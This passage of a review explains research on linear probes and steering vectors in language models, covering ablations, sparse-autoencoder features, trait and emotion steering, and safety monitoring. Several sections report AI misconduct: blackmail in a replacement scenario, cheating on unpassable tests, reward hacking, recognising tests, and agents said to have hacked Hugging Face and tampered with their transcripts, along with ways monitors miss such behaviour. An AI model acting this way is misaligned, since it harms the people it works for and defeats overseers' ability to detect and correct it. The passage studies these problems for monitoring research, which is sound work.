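| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
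| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes read phrase boundaries far better than chance, yet removing that information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Removing coarse parts of speech lowered its accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for random directions, so BERT evidently relies on them. Elazar and colleagues draw the same conclusion for grammatical roles, but the control doesn't support it. Removing grammatical roles took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing any 738 ruins its predictions.

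The researchers checked whether each removal was selective by giving the correct labels back to the model and retraining its last step. Accuracy recovered for every property except grammatical role, where it reached only 73.8%, so removing grammatical role had also removed other information.

Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (0.085). Six cases are too few to rule out a relationship, but the phrase-boundary case alone shows that high accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model uses the property. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites a finding closer to values, from Konrad and colleagues, that a model's activations linearly encode the moral framing of a text but the framing has no measurable effect on the model's verdicts.

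A null result from ablation also has limits. BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer used them by the end. The method also removes only what a linear classifier can find. When the researchers removed coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers could recover them with a loss of only 6 to 13 points. Barez and colleagues add that a model may hold the same information in several places, so unchanged behaviour does not prove that the information was unused.

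### A truth probe split into features

A probed direction usually mixes several concepts, and the model may use only some of them. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, separated a truth probe into parts with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of directions from a long fixed list:

activation ≈ f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + ...

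Each direction d is a feature, and f is its strength in the current activation. The features are "sparse" because only a few have a strength above zero at any one time. This study used 16,384 features. A linear probe's reading is roughly the sum of f × (w·d) over all the features.

The researchers gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. At layer 20, just before the answer, the probe distinguished true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features in two ways:

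- by alignment with the probe, which is the size of w·d
- by how much a small change in the feature's strength would change the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False"

The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, and the overlap stayed between 11 and 14% for top lists of 16 to 200 features. This is well above chance, which would give less than one shared feature in the top 100.

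The researchers then ablated groups of features by subtracting f × d for each feature. The "shared" group ranked high for both the probe and the model's output, while the "probe-only" group ranked high only for the probe.

| Features removed | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 13% with 16 features, 27% with 54 | 0.05 |
| Probe-only | 6% | 0.24 |
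| Random | 1% | Close to 0 |

The model always answered "True" or "False", so it remained coherent, though a one-word answer is a weak test of coherence. Removing probe-only features moved the reading almost five times as much as removing shared ones, but changed far fewer answers. So if a developer retrains a model and its "deception" reading falls, the retraining may have changed features that affect the reading but barely affect the model's behaviour.

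The contrast was smaller when the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers, and probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The flip rate also varied with the number of features. It peaked at 31% with 96 shared features and fell to 10% with all 126, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed the answer the other way.

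Ranking features by alignment also ignores how active they are. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a strength of 0.1 adds only 0.09 to the reading, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and a strength of 4 adds 1.2. Tiwari's team therefore selected 16 features by their contribution to the reading. Removing them flipped 17.6% of answers and shifted the reading by 0.40, more than any other group of that size on both measures. Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1%. So the model does depend on this direction to some extent, but we cannot tell from the probe's weights alone which parts of it matter.

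The ablations did not make the model more honest either. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, which explains part of the imbalance, but the ablation still flipped 12% of the "True" answers and only 4% of the "False" ones. The shared features may favour the answer "True" regardless of the statement.

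The study covers one model at one layer, and the method does not suit every probe. When the researchers tried it on a Qwen3 8B probe for code that cheats on tests, the sparse features accounted for only 26% of the probe's signal.

### Personality directions that read well and steer poorly

Frising and Balcells tested whether directions that detect personality can also change it. They had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, briefly explaining each answer. The questionnaire covers the "Big Five", the same personality traits that PVNI scores, with emotional stability in place of neuroticism. The model disagreed with the statement "I feel little concern for others" when answering as Tony Soprano and strongly agreed when answering as Logan Roy.

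The researchers then put the explanations into a prompt, told the model to respond in keeping with them, and asked it ten ordinary questions. For each trait and layer, they averaged the activations of all characters with the same score and fitted a linear regression to predict the score from the activation. They used the regression weights as the direction for both reading and steering.

The directions worked well as probes. They clearly separated adjectives that psychologists associate with the high and low ends of each trait, and the separation was best in the middle to late layers. Because the test adjectives appeared in the prompt, this is evidence that the model recognises personality descriptions, not that it has a particular personality.

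Steering worked in a narrow setting. The model had to pick the five statements that fitted it best from a list of ten, half of them outgoing ("I make friends easily") and half reserved ("I don't talk a lot"). As the steering strength rose from negative to positive, its choices switched from reserved to outgoing. The test was made easier by taking half of the statements from the questionnaire used to derive the directions. Even so, only directions fitted on activations averaged over the prompt steered reliably, while those fitted on the prompt's last token failed.

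When the prompt also described an outgoing character, steering had no effect at any strength Frising and Balcells tried. It also hardly changed answers to open questions, such as a request to describe a difficult decision, though they judged this by reading the answers and could have missed subtle effects. They suggest that the situation in the prompt may override the steering.

They added the direction only at the last token of the prompt, which may also have contributed. A multiple-choice answer comes right after that token, but the model generates most of a long reply without further steering.

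A company could easily misread either result. Customers would notice almost no difference in the assistant, even though success on the questionnaire would suggest that the company can control its personality. Personality may still influence what the assistant writes despite the failure on open questions, because this direction may summarise character descriptions well but poorly match whatever shapes the model's own style.

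### Traits that steering cannot increase

Steering a model towards a trait it already has may do very little. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. For each trait, they had a model answer questions with an instruction to show the trait and with an instruction to avoid it, and took the difference in means between the two sets of responses as the trait's direction. They then added this direction at every step of new responses, at five strengths, and gpt-oss-20b rated from 0 to 100 how strongly the responses expressed the trait.

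A trait counted as "natural" if its average score without steering was at least 70 and maximum steering raised it by no more than 10 points. It counted as "steerable" if its average started below 70 and rose by at least 10 points.

| Kind of trait | Number | Natural in Qwen | Average gain in Qwen | Natural in gpt-oss | Average gain in gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's manner | 17 | 6 | 18.4 | 6 | 11.6 |
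| General character and style | 19 | 3 | 21.4 | 7 | 11.3 |
| Teaching young children | 8 | 6 | 8.1 | 7 | 3.7 |
| Carrying out tasks as an agent | 9 | 9 | 3.8 | 9 | 2.4 |

All nine agent traits, such as being resourceful, collaborative and ethical, were classed as "natural" in both models, and their scores barely moved. A trait must have a small gain to count as natural, but the pattern does not depend on that requirement. The only trait in either model with both a high starting score and a gain above 10 was optimism in gpt-oss, which started at 76.0 and rose by 10.3.

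The scale's upper limit can explain much of this. A model that scores 92 for patience can gain at most 8 points, however well the direction captures patience. The BACH-V study had a similar limit when it steered models already nearly certain of their answers. Steering away from a natural trait would be more informative because the score has plenty of room to fall, but Zeng and colleagues did not test negative strengths systematically.

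The largest gains were for exaggerated or undesirable styles. In Qwen, the top five included being hyperbolic, impolite and prone to hallucination (stating made-up facts). Zeng and colleagues say that they ran no controls with random directions, and such controls matter most for these traits. A strong push in any direction may degrade a model's answers, and a judge could score the errors as hallucination.

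For "evil" in gpt-oss, the standard method produced no direction. The model refused to write responses when its instructions called for an evil character, so there was nothing to average. This failure does not establish that the model has no internal direction for evil conduct. When the researchers computed a direction from a version that others had retrained to put finishing a task above honesty and consent, and added it to the original model, the average evil score reached 61.6. The scores varied widely, and in some responses the model wrote in its reasoning that it was heading towards harmful content, then changed course.

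Failure to extract a direction from a model is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it. The successful transfer also does not show that gpt-oss is disposed to evil, since it would not write the examples without the added vector.

### When an unused direction passes every test

Steering can also succeed along a direction that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a toy network. It turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and then computes

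output = 2 × second entry + third entry

so the output always equals x. The third entry carries the signal. The first also contains x, but no later step reads it. The second could change the output, but it is 0 for every input.

The direction (1, 1, 0) leaves out the third entry completely. Yet with an input of 4, it appears to pass every test:

| | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (4, 0, 4) | 4 |
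| Steered by adding 2 × (1, 1, 0) | (6, 2, 4) | 8 |
| With (1, 1, 0) ablated | (2, -2, 4) | 0 |

Used as a probe, the direction gives a reading of 4, which is exactly right. Steering along the direction raises the output, and ablating the direction eliminates it. Both interventions give the second entry a value that it never has on a real input, so they create a route through the network that was not in use before.

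Ablating only the first entry of the direction gives (0, 0, 4), and ablating only the second leaves (4, 0, 4). The output is 4 both times, so neither entry is necessary to produce it.

Makelov and colleagues demonstrated the effect with patching, which copies part of a model's activation on one input into its run on another. They had GPT-2 Small complete sentences in which Mary and John go shopping and John then gives something to someone, so the correct next word is "Mary". Patching a single learned direction inside an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Patching the layer's entire activation, which includes that direction, did not reduce it. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later steps, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

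A direction in the residual stream passed the same check. The reduction was 140.7% with that part included and 127.5% without it. Makelov's team argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion, which is somewhat reassuring because many value probes read activations there.

Wu and colleagues, whose reply Tanyel and Ayvaz discuss, dispute the word "illusion" and think such an effect may reveal real structure that the model is not using. Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest also measuring the effect of copying the whole activation, since this transfers only what the network itself computed. They found that learned directions often changed the output more than copying the whole activation did, mainly because the directions had been trained to produce large effects. Difference-in-means directions are not trained this way, and the theory predicts that, under certain conditions, their effect will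 not exceed that of the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested patching in models that had not been trained as assistants, so their figures do not apply directly to steering a chatbot.

If a company steers its assistant along a value probe's "malice" direction and gets malicious replies, it has shown that the assistant can produce such replies when someone alters its activations, but not that malice had been influencing the assistant all along. To find out whether the direction plays a part in ordinary replies, the company would have to compare ordinary conversations with different probe readings and keep its steering within the range of readings found in them.

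A failed intervention does not prove that a trait is absent. Suppose a model is honest whenever either of two entries in its activation vector is positive, and both usually are. Ablating one leaves the model just as honest, even though it uses both, and steering along either cannot make it more honest. Ablating both would reveal the dependence, but a researcher who knows of only one would miss it.

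### Different vectors with the same effect

Even when steering changes the right behavior, the result does not single out one direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that infinitely many vectors can have the same effect. For a small push, the change in the model's scores for the next token is approximately

change in scores = α × J × v

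where J is a table of how sensitive each score is to each entry of the activation. If the later layers ignore some direction, J times that direction is zero. Adding any amount of it to v therefore gives a different vector with the same output. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the observations cannot settle its value.

Suppose the score for a kind reply is twice the first entry of the activation plus the second, and later layers ignore the third. Then all of these vectors raise the score by 2:

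- (1, 0, 0)
- (0, 2, 0), which is at right angles to the first
- (1, 0, 5)
- (1, 0, -5), which points almost the opposite way from (1, 0, 5), with a cosine of -0.92

Any of the four vectors will do for someone who only wants kinder replies, but they are not interchangeable as probes. On the activation (2, 0, 1), the vector (1, 0, 5) gives a reading of 7 and (1, 0, -5) gives a reading of -3. Both vectors would pass a steering test equally well, even though the first reading indicates high kindness and the second indicates the reverse. A successful steering test therefore cannot validate a probe's readings.

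Venkatesh and Kurapath looked for this effect in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, using difference-in-means vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. When they added a random vector at right angles to the steering vector, classifier scores for the resulting texts differed by an average of only 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. They also compared the difference in means with the direction along which the activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two had a cosine similarity of -0.54, but the scores of the steered texts differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

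The experiments are less conclusive than the argument. The random vectors in the first test had length 1, which may be small next to the steering vector. Two vectors that both fail to change a trait would also look equivalent, so the comparison means little without the size of each vector's own effect. The outputs also differed. Adding a random vector as long as the steering vector moved Qwen's next-token scores for formality by 40.9 units, almost as much as steering itself had (43.7). The classifiers may have been too coarse to register the difference.

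The proof is also limited because it relies on the linear approximation, which gets worse as the push gets stronger. J changes from prompt to prompt too, so a direction that later layers ignore in one conversation may matter in another. Testing a vector on many prompts and at several strengths can therefore rule out some of the alternatives. Ordinary activations can rule out more. If the third entry in the toy example does not differ between kind and unkind replies, a difference in means will be close to (1, 0, 0) or some other vector without a large third entry. The evidence for preferring that vector as a probe then comes from the examples, so it depends on their quality.

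## Probe readings in products, monitoring and research

When a probe reading appears in a product or safety report, people usually see only a trait name and a number. In response, they may rewrite a chatbot's instructions, stop a running agent or trust an assistant more. Whether this is justified depends on what the reading has been checked against.

### Trait scores for people who design chatbots

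Many chatbot services let users create characters by writing a system prompt. Users cannot easily predict how a character will behave, and a prompt that asks for support may produce flattery. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) built an interface that shows designers their chatbot's trait scores before the first conversation.

The interface covers eight dimensions, such as empathetic to unempathetic, sycophantic to honest, and hallucinatory to truthful. For each dimension, Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote five pairs of opposite system prompts and 40 situations, such as a close friend losing a job. Llama 3.2 3B responded to every situation under every prompt, giving 400 responses. GPT-4.1 mini rated how strongly each response showed the trait, and the researchers dropped responses that did not match their prompt. The direction is the difference in mean activations between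 the remaining responses for the two ends, scaled to length 1. Although the direction comes from whole responses, the interface scores a new system prompt using the reading at its last token, before the chatbot has written anything. Scores were stable only for complete, properly punctuated sentences, and short prompts got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning.

To put the traits on a common scale, the researchers had Haiku write prompts that expressed each trait, or its opposite, as strongly as possible. They divided positive scores by the highest score among these prompts and negative scores by the absolute value of the lowest. A circular chart shows the results, with longer wedges for stronger traits.

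To validate the scores, Karny and colleagues had Haiku write system prompts meant to express each trait at a level from 1 to 5, with five prompts per level. They calculated R², the share of the variation in scores that the intended level accounts for. R² was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, about 0.56 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same prompts to choose the layer.

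The more important limitation is that this test compares the scores with the behavior Haiku's prompts were meant to produce, not with what the chatbots did. A score could track how much a prompt mentions honesty even if the resulting chatbot often misleads people. The study's measure of "AI behavior" has the same limitation, since it compares the scores of the participants' final system prompts, not the chatbots' replies.

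The gap is probably widest for hallucination. How often a chatbot makes up facts depends on what people ask and what the model knows, and a system prompt contains little information about either. Karny and colleagues say the R² is low because hallucination is hard to elicit consistently. They add that refusals may have left fewer usable examples for the safety-related traits.

### Eleven misjudged traits

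Karny and colleagues tested the interface with 80 people in the United States, who each designed a chatbot for emotional support. Participants first predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, how strongly their prompt would bring out each trait. Then 42 saw the chart, while the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone had ten minutes to talk to their chatbot and could revise the prompt.

The researchers could compare predictions with scores for 15 of the 16 traits, because no prompt had a positive score for "toxic". The predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of these traits. Participants expected more empathy, encouragement and honesty than the scores indicated, and less sycophancy and far less seriousness. The paper calls the scores "ground truth" and concludes that users misjudge how their chatbots will behave.

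That conclusion treats the probe's output as the trait itself. The predictions correlated positively with the scores for all 15 traits (0.68 for empathy), so participants had a fair idea of which prompts would score higher. Their predictions differed from the scores in level, but the level of the scores depends on the rescaling because raw probe scores have no natural unit.

For example, suppose a participant predicts 8 out of 10 for empathy, which is 0.6 on a scale from -1 to 1, and their prompt has a raw score of 2. If Haiku's most empathetic prompt had a raw score of 5, the displayed score is 0.4 and the participant has overestimated it. If that prompt had a raw score of 2.5, the displayed score is 0.8 and the participant has underestimated it. The chatbot is equally empathetic in both cases. To find out whether the participant was right about the chatbot, the researchers would have had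 to measure its replies.

Karny and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, saying that the coarse answer scale may have made the predictions look too extreme and that people may be better calibrated than the study suggests. They also note that GPT-4.1 mini's ratings may differ from human judgments, that more complex methods may represent traits more faithfully than a difference in means, and that problems with companion chatbots typically emerge over weeks or months.

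Participants rated the chart's helpfulness 5.98 out of 7 on average. But those who saw it wrote about as many prompts as the control group (1.64 compared with 1.58), ended up with similar trait scores and were no more confident that they could predict unintended behavior.

Participants who saw the chart reported more trust in their chatbot afterwards than those who did not, at 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13 (p = 0.042). This is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that the chart increased trust. The group that saw the chart had started with slightly higher trust, though not significantly so, and the change from before to after did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). Any increase in trust is a benefit only if the scores predict how the chatbot behaves.

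One participant's experience is more encouraging. They had asked for honesty, the chart indicated that honesty was not a priority, and the chatbot then gave false information. One case can't show how often such warnings are right, but a larger study could measure this.

Karny and colleagues suggest that chatbot platforms could adopt standard trait disclosures, like nutrition labels. A laboratory can check a food label's sugar content without relying on the manufacturer's method. A chatbot label would need a similar independent check, such as measuring how often the chatbot agrees with false claims in a published set of conversations.

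### Emotion vectors in Claude

Anthropic's research on emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 goes much further in establishing what its readings are about. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards and computed

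emotion vector = average over that emotion's stories - average over all emotions

They then removed from each vector the main directions along which emotionally neutral text varies.

The readings respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. In the later layers, the "terrified" reading reflected the danger of the situation rather than the mood the user expressed. It rose when the dose was changed from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, although the user sounds equally cheerful in both versions.

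The emotion vectors mostly follow the current speaker, so readings reflect the user's emotions during the user's message and the assistant's during its reply. A separate set of directions tracks the other speaker's emotions. Neither set is specific to the assistant, since relabelling the speakers as "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave very similar directions. Readings at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the reply, best predicted the assistant's tone. They had a correlation of 0.87 with the average reading over the start of the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message.

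In one test scenario, the "desperate" reading jumped when the model read an email from an executive begging a colleague to keep his affair secret. A panel showing "desperation: high" at that moment would reflect the executive's desperation, not the model's.

The readings also last only as long as the emotion is relevant to the current text. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a more lasting signal by training a classifier on dialogues in which a character expressed an emotion, hid it or talked about something else. On held-out dialogues, the classifier picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue (chance is about 7%). But the passages in ordinary documents where it gave its highest readings contained little discernible emotion, so the researchers suspected that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. They do not rule out a lasting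 emotional state, which the model could encode nonlinearly or recover when needed by attending to earlier tokens.

Steering had large effects on behavior. In the blackmail scenario, an AI assistant learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version was too aware of being tested to blackmail anyone. They steered with vectors scaled to 5% of the average activation length:

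| Steering | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

The "desperate" vector had a similar effect on programming tasks whose tests the model could not pass honestly. Changing the steering from 10% away from "desperate" to 10% towards it raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. In one transcript, the model cheated under this steering with no clear sign of desperation in its writing, so a monitor that looked for agitated language would have missed the influence.

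These results do not establish "calm" as a general measure of good conduct. Steering towards "calm", "happy" or "loving" made the model more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it harsher. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. With the strongest steering away from "calm", the model often emailed the whole company about the affair. This did not count as blackmail, so the blackmail rate alone understated how badly the model behaved.

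Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean behavior modelled on that of people under the influence of an emotion, and say that this does not imply any subjective experience. They also expect many other representations to contribute to blackmail and cheating. Their results support using a "desperate" reading as a possible sign of pressure in the current situation, but do not show that the model is disposed to blackmail people in general.

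### Readings in system cards

Anthropic also uses emotion probes in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The card for Claude Mythos Preview includes an assessment of the model's welfare based on these probes, the model's behavior and its statements about itself. The same card describes attempts to measure whether the model recognizes tests without saying so, and to inhibit its internal representations of being tested.

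*Emotion Probes*, an online summary of the card, reports that the welfare assessment took readings on 450 questions about the model's own circumstances, and that these were less negative than those of earlier models. Where readings, behavior and self-reports agree, the summary describes them as "modest evidence" of something real. This caution is appropriate because training a model to write contentedly about itself could change all three at once, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

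Questioning a model can change its readings, as it did in Martorell and Bianchi's study, and the wording of the question may matter too. The LessWrong commentary *fable and mythos model welfare* reports that the later Mythos 5 had higher readings for joy and tranquility, and lower ones for sadness and fear, when a question began with a greeting from Anthropic's welfare team. A card that included only the readings with the greeting would make the model seem happier. Publishing the readings with and without it lets readers see how much the result depends on who appears to be asking.

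### Scoring one model's messages with another

Some researchers run probes on a different model from the one that wrote the text. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) gave 50 agents their own personas and memories but no task, and let them post and send messages on three simulated platforms. They ran the same world ten times. The agents used Qwen3.5 122B, but the researchers scored the messages by running them through Llama 3.1 8B for 11 emotions and through Qwen3 32B for 241 trait scales, including the Assistant Axis.

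The readings therefore come from two models that only processed the finished text. If a hostile agent wrote friendly messages, the readings would probably be friendly too, because the method doesn't measure the agent's own activations, where signs of hostility might appear. The method is closer to sentiment analysis of the messages than to probing the agent that wrote them.

Such scores can still be useful for prediction. When two agents first made contact, the researchers compared their messages over a two-hour window. Pairs whose expressed emotions were both similar and unusually strong formed a lasting connection at 1.24 times the average rate. For traits, the rate was 1.30 times the average. These differences are small in absolute terms because the average rate was only 4.2% per hour of contact. Adding the readings also did not improve predictions based on the number of messages between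 the pair, and the pattern did not appear in ten runs with Llama 4 Scout.

Readings of the agents' written reasoning helped predict what the agents would do next, even after the researchers removed each agent's usual habits from the data. This signal lost half its strength in 1 to 1.5 hours, and beyond six hours the correlation was only about 0.03 to 0.05. Alisch and colleagues call the emotions and traits "expressed", which describes the measurement well. They also call what an agent expresses a "genuine short-lived state", which goes beyond the measurement because the readings cannot distinguish a state of the agent from a feature of its writing.

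### An act in progress

Researchers can also use a probe to make a narrower claim, that a model is doing a particular thing now. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes such probes for reward hacking, which means satisfying a test or grader without doing the intended task. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs by three capable open models on three common agent benchmarks. Its examples include copying a solution from memory and reasoning about hidden tests.

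The researchers computed a difference in means from simple synthetic code examples. They report that the probes generalise well beyond those examples and catch cases that language models miss when monitoring an agent's written reasoning. Agents may leave incriminating steps out of that reasoning. Goodfire cites an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face to find out how to cheat on an evaluation, and tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

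The claim "this agent is gaming its test" is easier to check than "this model is dishonest", because an investigator can compare each alarm with the code and the agent's actions without predicting what the agent would do in other situations.

It is still unclear, though, what the reading refers to. The internet texts that activated the direction most strongly included a passage about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests. The model was only reading about this practice, so an agent that is asked to write about rigged benchmarks might also set off the alarm. High readings during reward hacking are therefore not enough on their own to support the claim that models "know" (Goodfire's own quotation marks) they are reward hacking.

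Goodfire proposes using alarms to pause runs and to find faulty test environments, so that developers can fix the environments before further training. Training a model against a probe is riskier, because the reading can stop tracking the trait.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate probe can give mostly false alarms if it looks for something rare. Take a probe that catches 95% of cases and gives a false alarm in 1% of other conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 is a real case, 100,000 conversations give:

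| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other conversations | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are correct. For half of all alarms to be correct while still catching 95% of cases, the developer would have to reduce the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1%. AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how common the cases are.

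If half of all runs involved reward hacking, the lowest rate Goodfire found, 99% of the same probe's alarms would be correct. A monitor that works well on test runs where reward hacking is common may therefore overwhelm its operators with false alarms in ordinary use, where it is rare.

A second detector with the same error rates, run only on the 1,094 flagged conversations, would flag about 90 real cases and 10 others, so 90% of the remaining alarms would be right. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If both respond to alarming words, they will tend to flag the same harmless conversations, and the second check will help much less.

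An average false alarm rate can also hide large differences between kinds of text. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in four models. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but 29 to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. If 2,000 of the 100,000 conversations were of this kind and the probe flagged 35% of them, those conversations alone would cause 700 false alarms. Someone who asks about overdoses for a nursing course would be much more likely to trigger a false alarm than someone who asks for a recipe.

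### When the model is updated

Developers regularly replace a model with a further trained version, and an old probe may not work on the new one. Tsatsos tested this by applying each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its original model. One was a chat model and the other a reasoning model distilled from a stronger model (trained on text the stronger model wrote). Tsatsos had trained the probes on 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests shared alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a Python program and in one about murder.

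In the successor models, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. But the probes' AUROC changed by only -0.011 to +0.027 on prompts of the same kind, and by -0.015 to +0.053 on a separate set.

A two-dimensional example shows how both can be true. Suppose the probe's weights are (1, 0), and the difference between the average unsafe and safe activations is (4, 0) in the old model and (4, 2.3) in the new one. The difference has rotated by 30 degrees, but the probe ignores the second entry, so the average readings of the two groups are still 4 apart.

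AUROC can stay the same while the readings shift. If an update raised every reading by 1, the ranking would not change, but more texts would exceed a fixed alarm threshold. Tsatsos found that, at their default threshold, the probes flagged 29-42% of harmless but alarming requests in the original models and 38-68% in the distilled ones. Thresholds also did not carry over between sets of prompts. A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe requests in the training set caught only 19-34% of toxic requests in the other set.

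People read the number itself on a trait display, so a company could mistake such a shift in the "benevolence" reading for its assistant becoming kinder.

Sofroniew and colleagues compared Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They used the same emotion vectors for both versions and assumed that the vectors had kept their meaning. After post-training, readings for emotions such as "brooding" and "gloomy" were higher, and those for "playful" and "exuberant" were lower. The changes on neutral prompts correlated at 0.90 with the changes on emotionally difficult ones. A more subdued assistant could produce this pattern, but so could a general shift in the activations at the token where they took the readings, and such a shift can be hard to rule out. The replies they print did become more sober, which favours the first explanation.

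Tsatsos's results are encouraging for probes of users' requests, since both versions of a model need to detect harmful ones. They are less relevant to probes of the assistant's own tendencies, which post-training is meant to change. After an update, a company would have to compare the readings of such a probe with the new model's behavior before relying on the probe again.

Sometimes an old probe cannot run on the new model at all. The activations of Qwen2.5-Math-7B have 3,584 entries and those of Qwen2.5-14B have 5,120, so a probe for one has the wrong number of weights for the other. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, studied whether developers can predict how well a new probe will work before they train it. They trained probes on 20 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using between 32 and a million labelled examples, and defined a probe's error as 1 minus its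 AUROC. For judging whether statements are true, the errors of a probe that reads all layers of a Qwen2.5 model approximately followed

lowest error = 0.15 × N^-0.22

error = lowest error + (0.5 - lowest error) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D × √N)

where N is the number of parameters in billions and D is the number of labelled examples. With no examples, the error is 0.5, which is chance. These formulas give:

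| Labelled examples | Error with 7 billion parameters | Error with 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The same kind of formula fitted other tasks and model families, with different constants. When Wu and Wei fitted it to the smaller models in a family, it predicted the error for the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. Such predictions can help a safety team decide how many examples to label.

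A lower error means that a probe predicts its labels more reliably, whether or not those labels match the concept it is named after. In Wu and Wei's sycophancy examples, a user states a claim, the assistant always agrees, and the label depends on whether the claim is false. A probe could therefore reach zero error by recognising only false claims. If larger models represent facts more clearly, their "sycophancy" probes will have lower error even if the models are as sycophantic as smaller ones.
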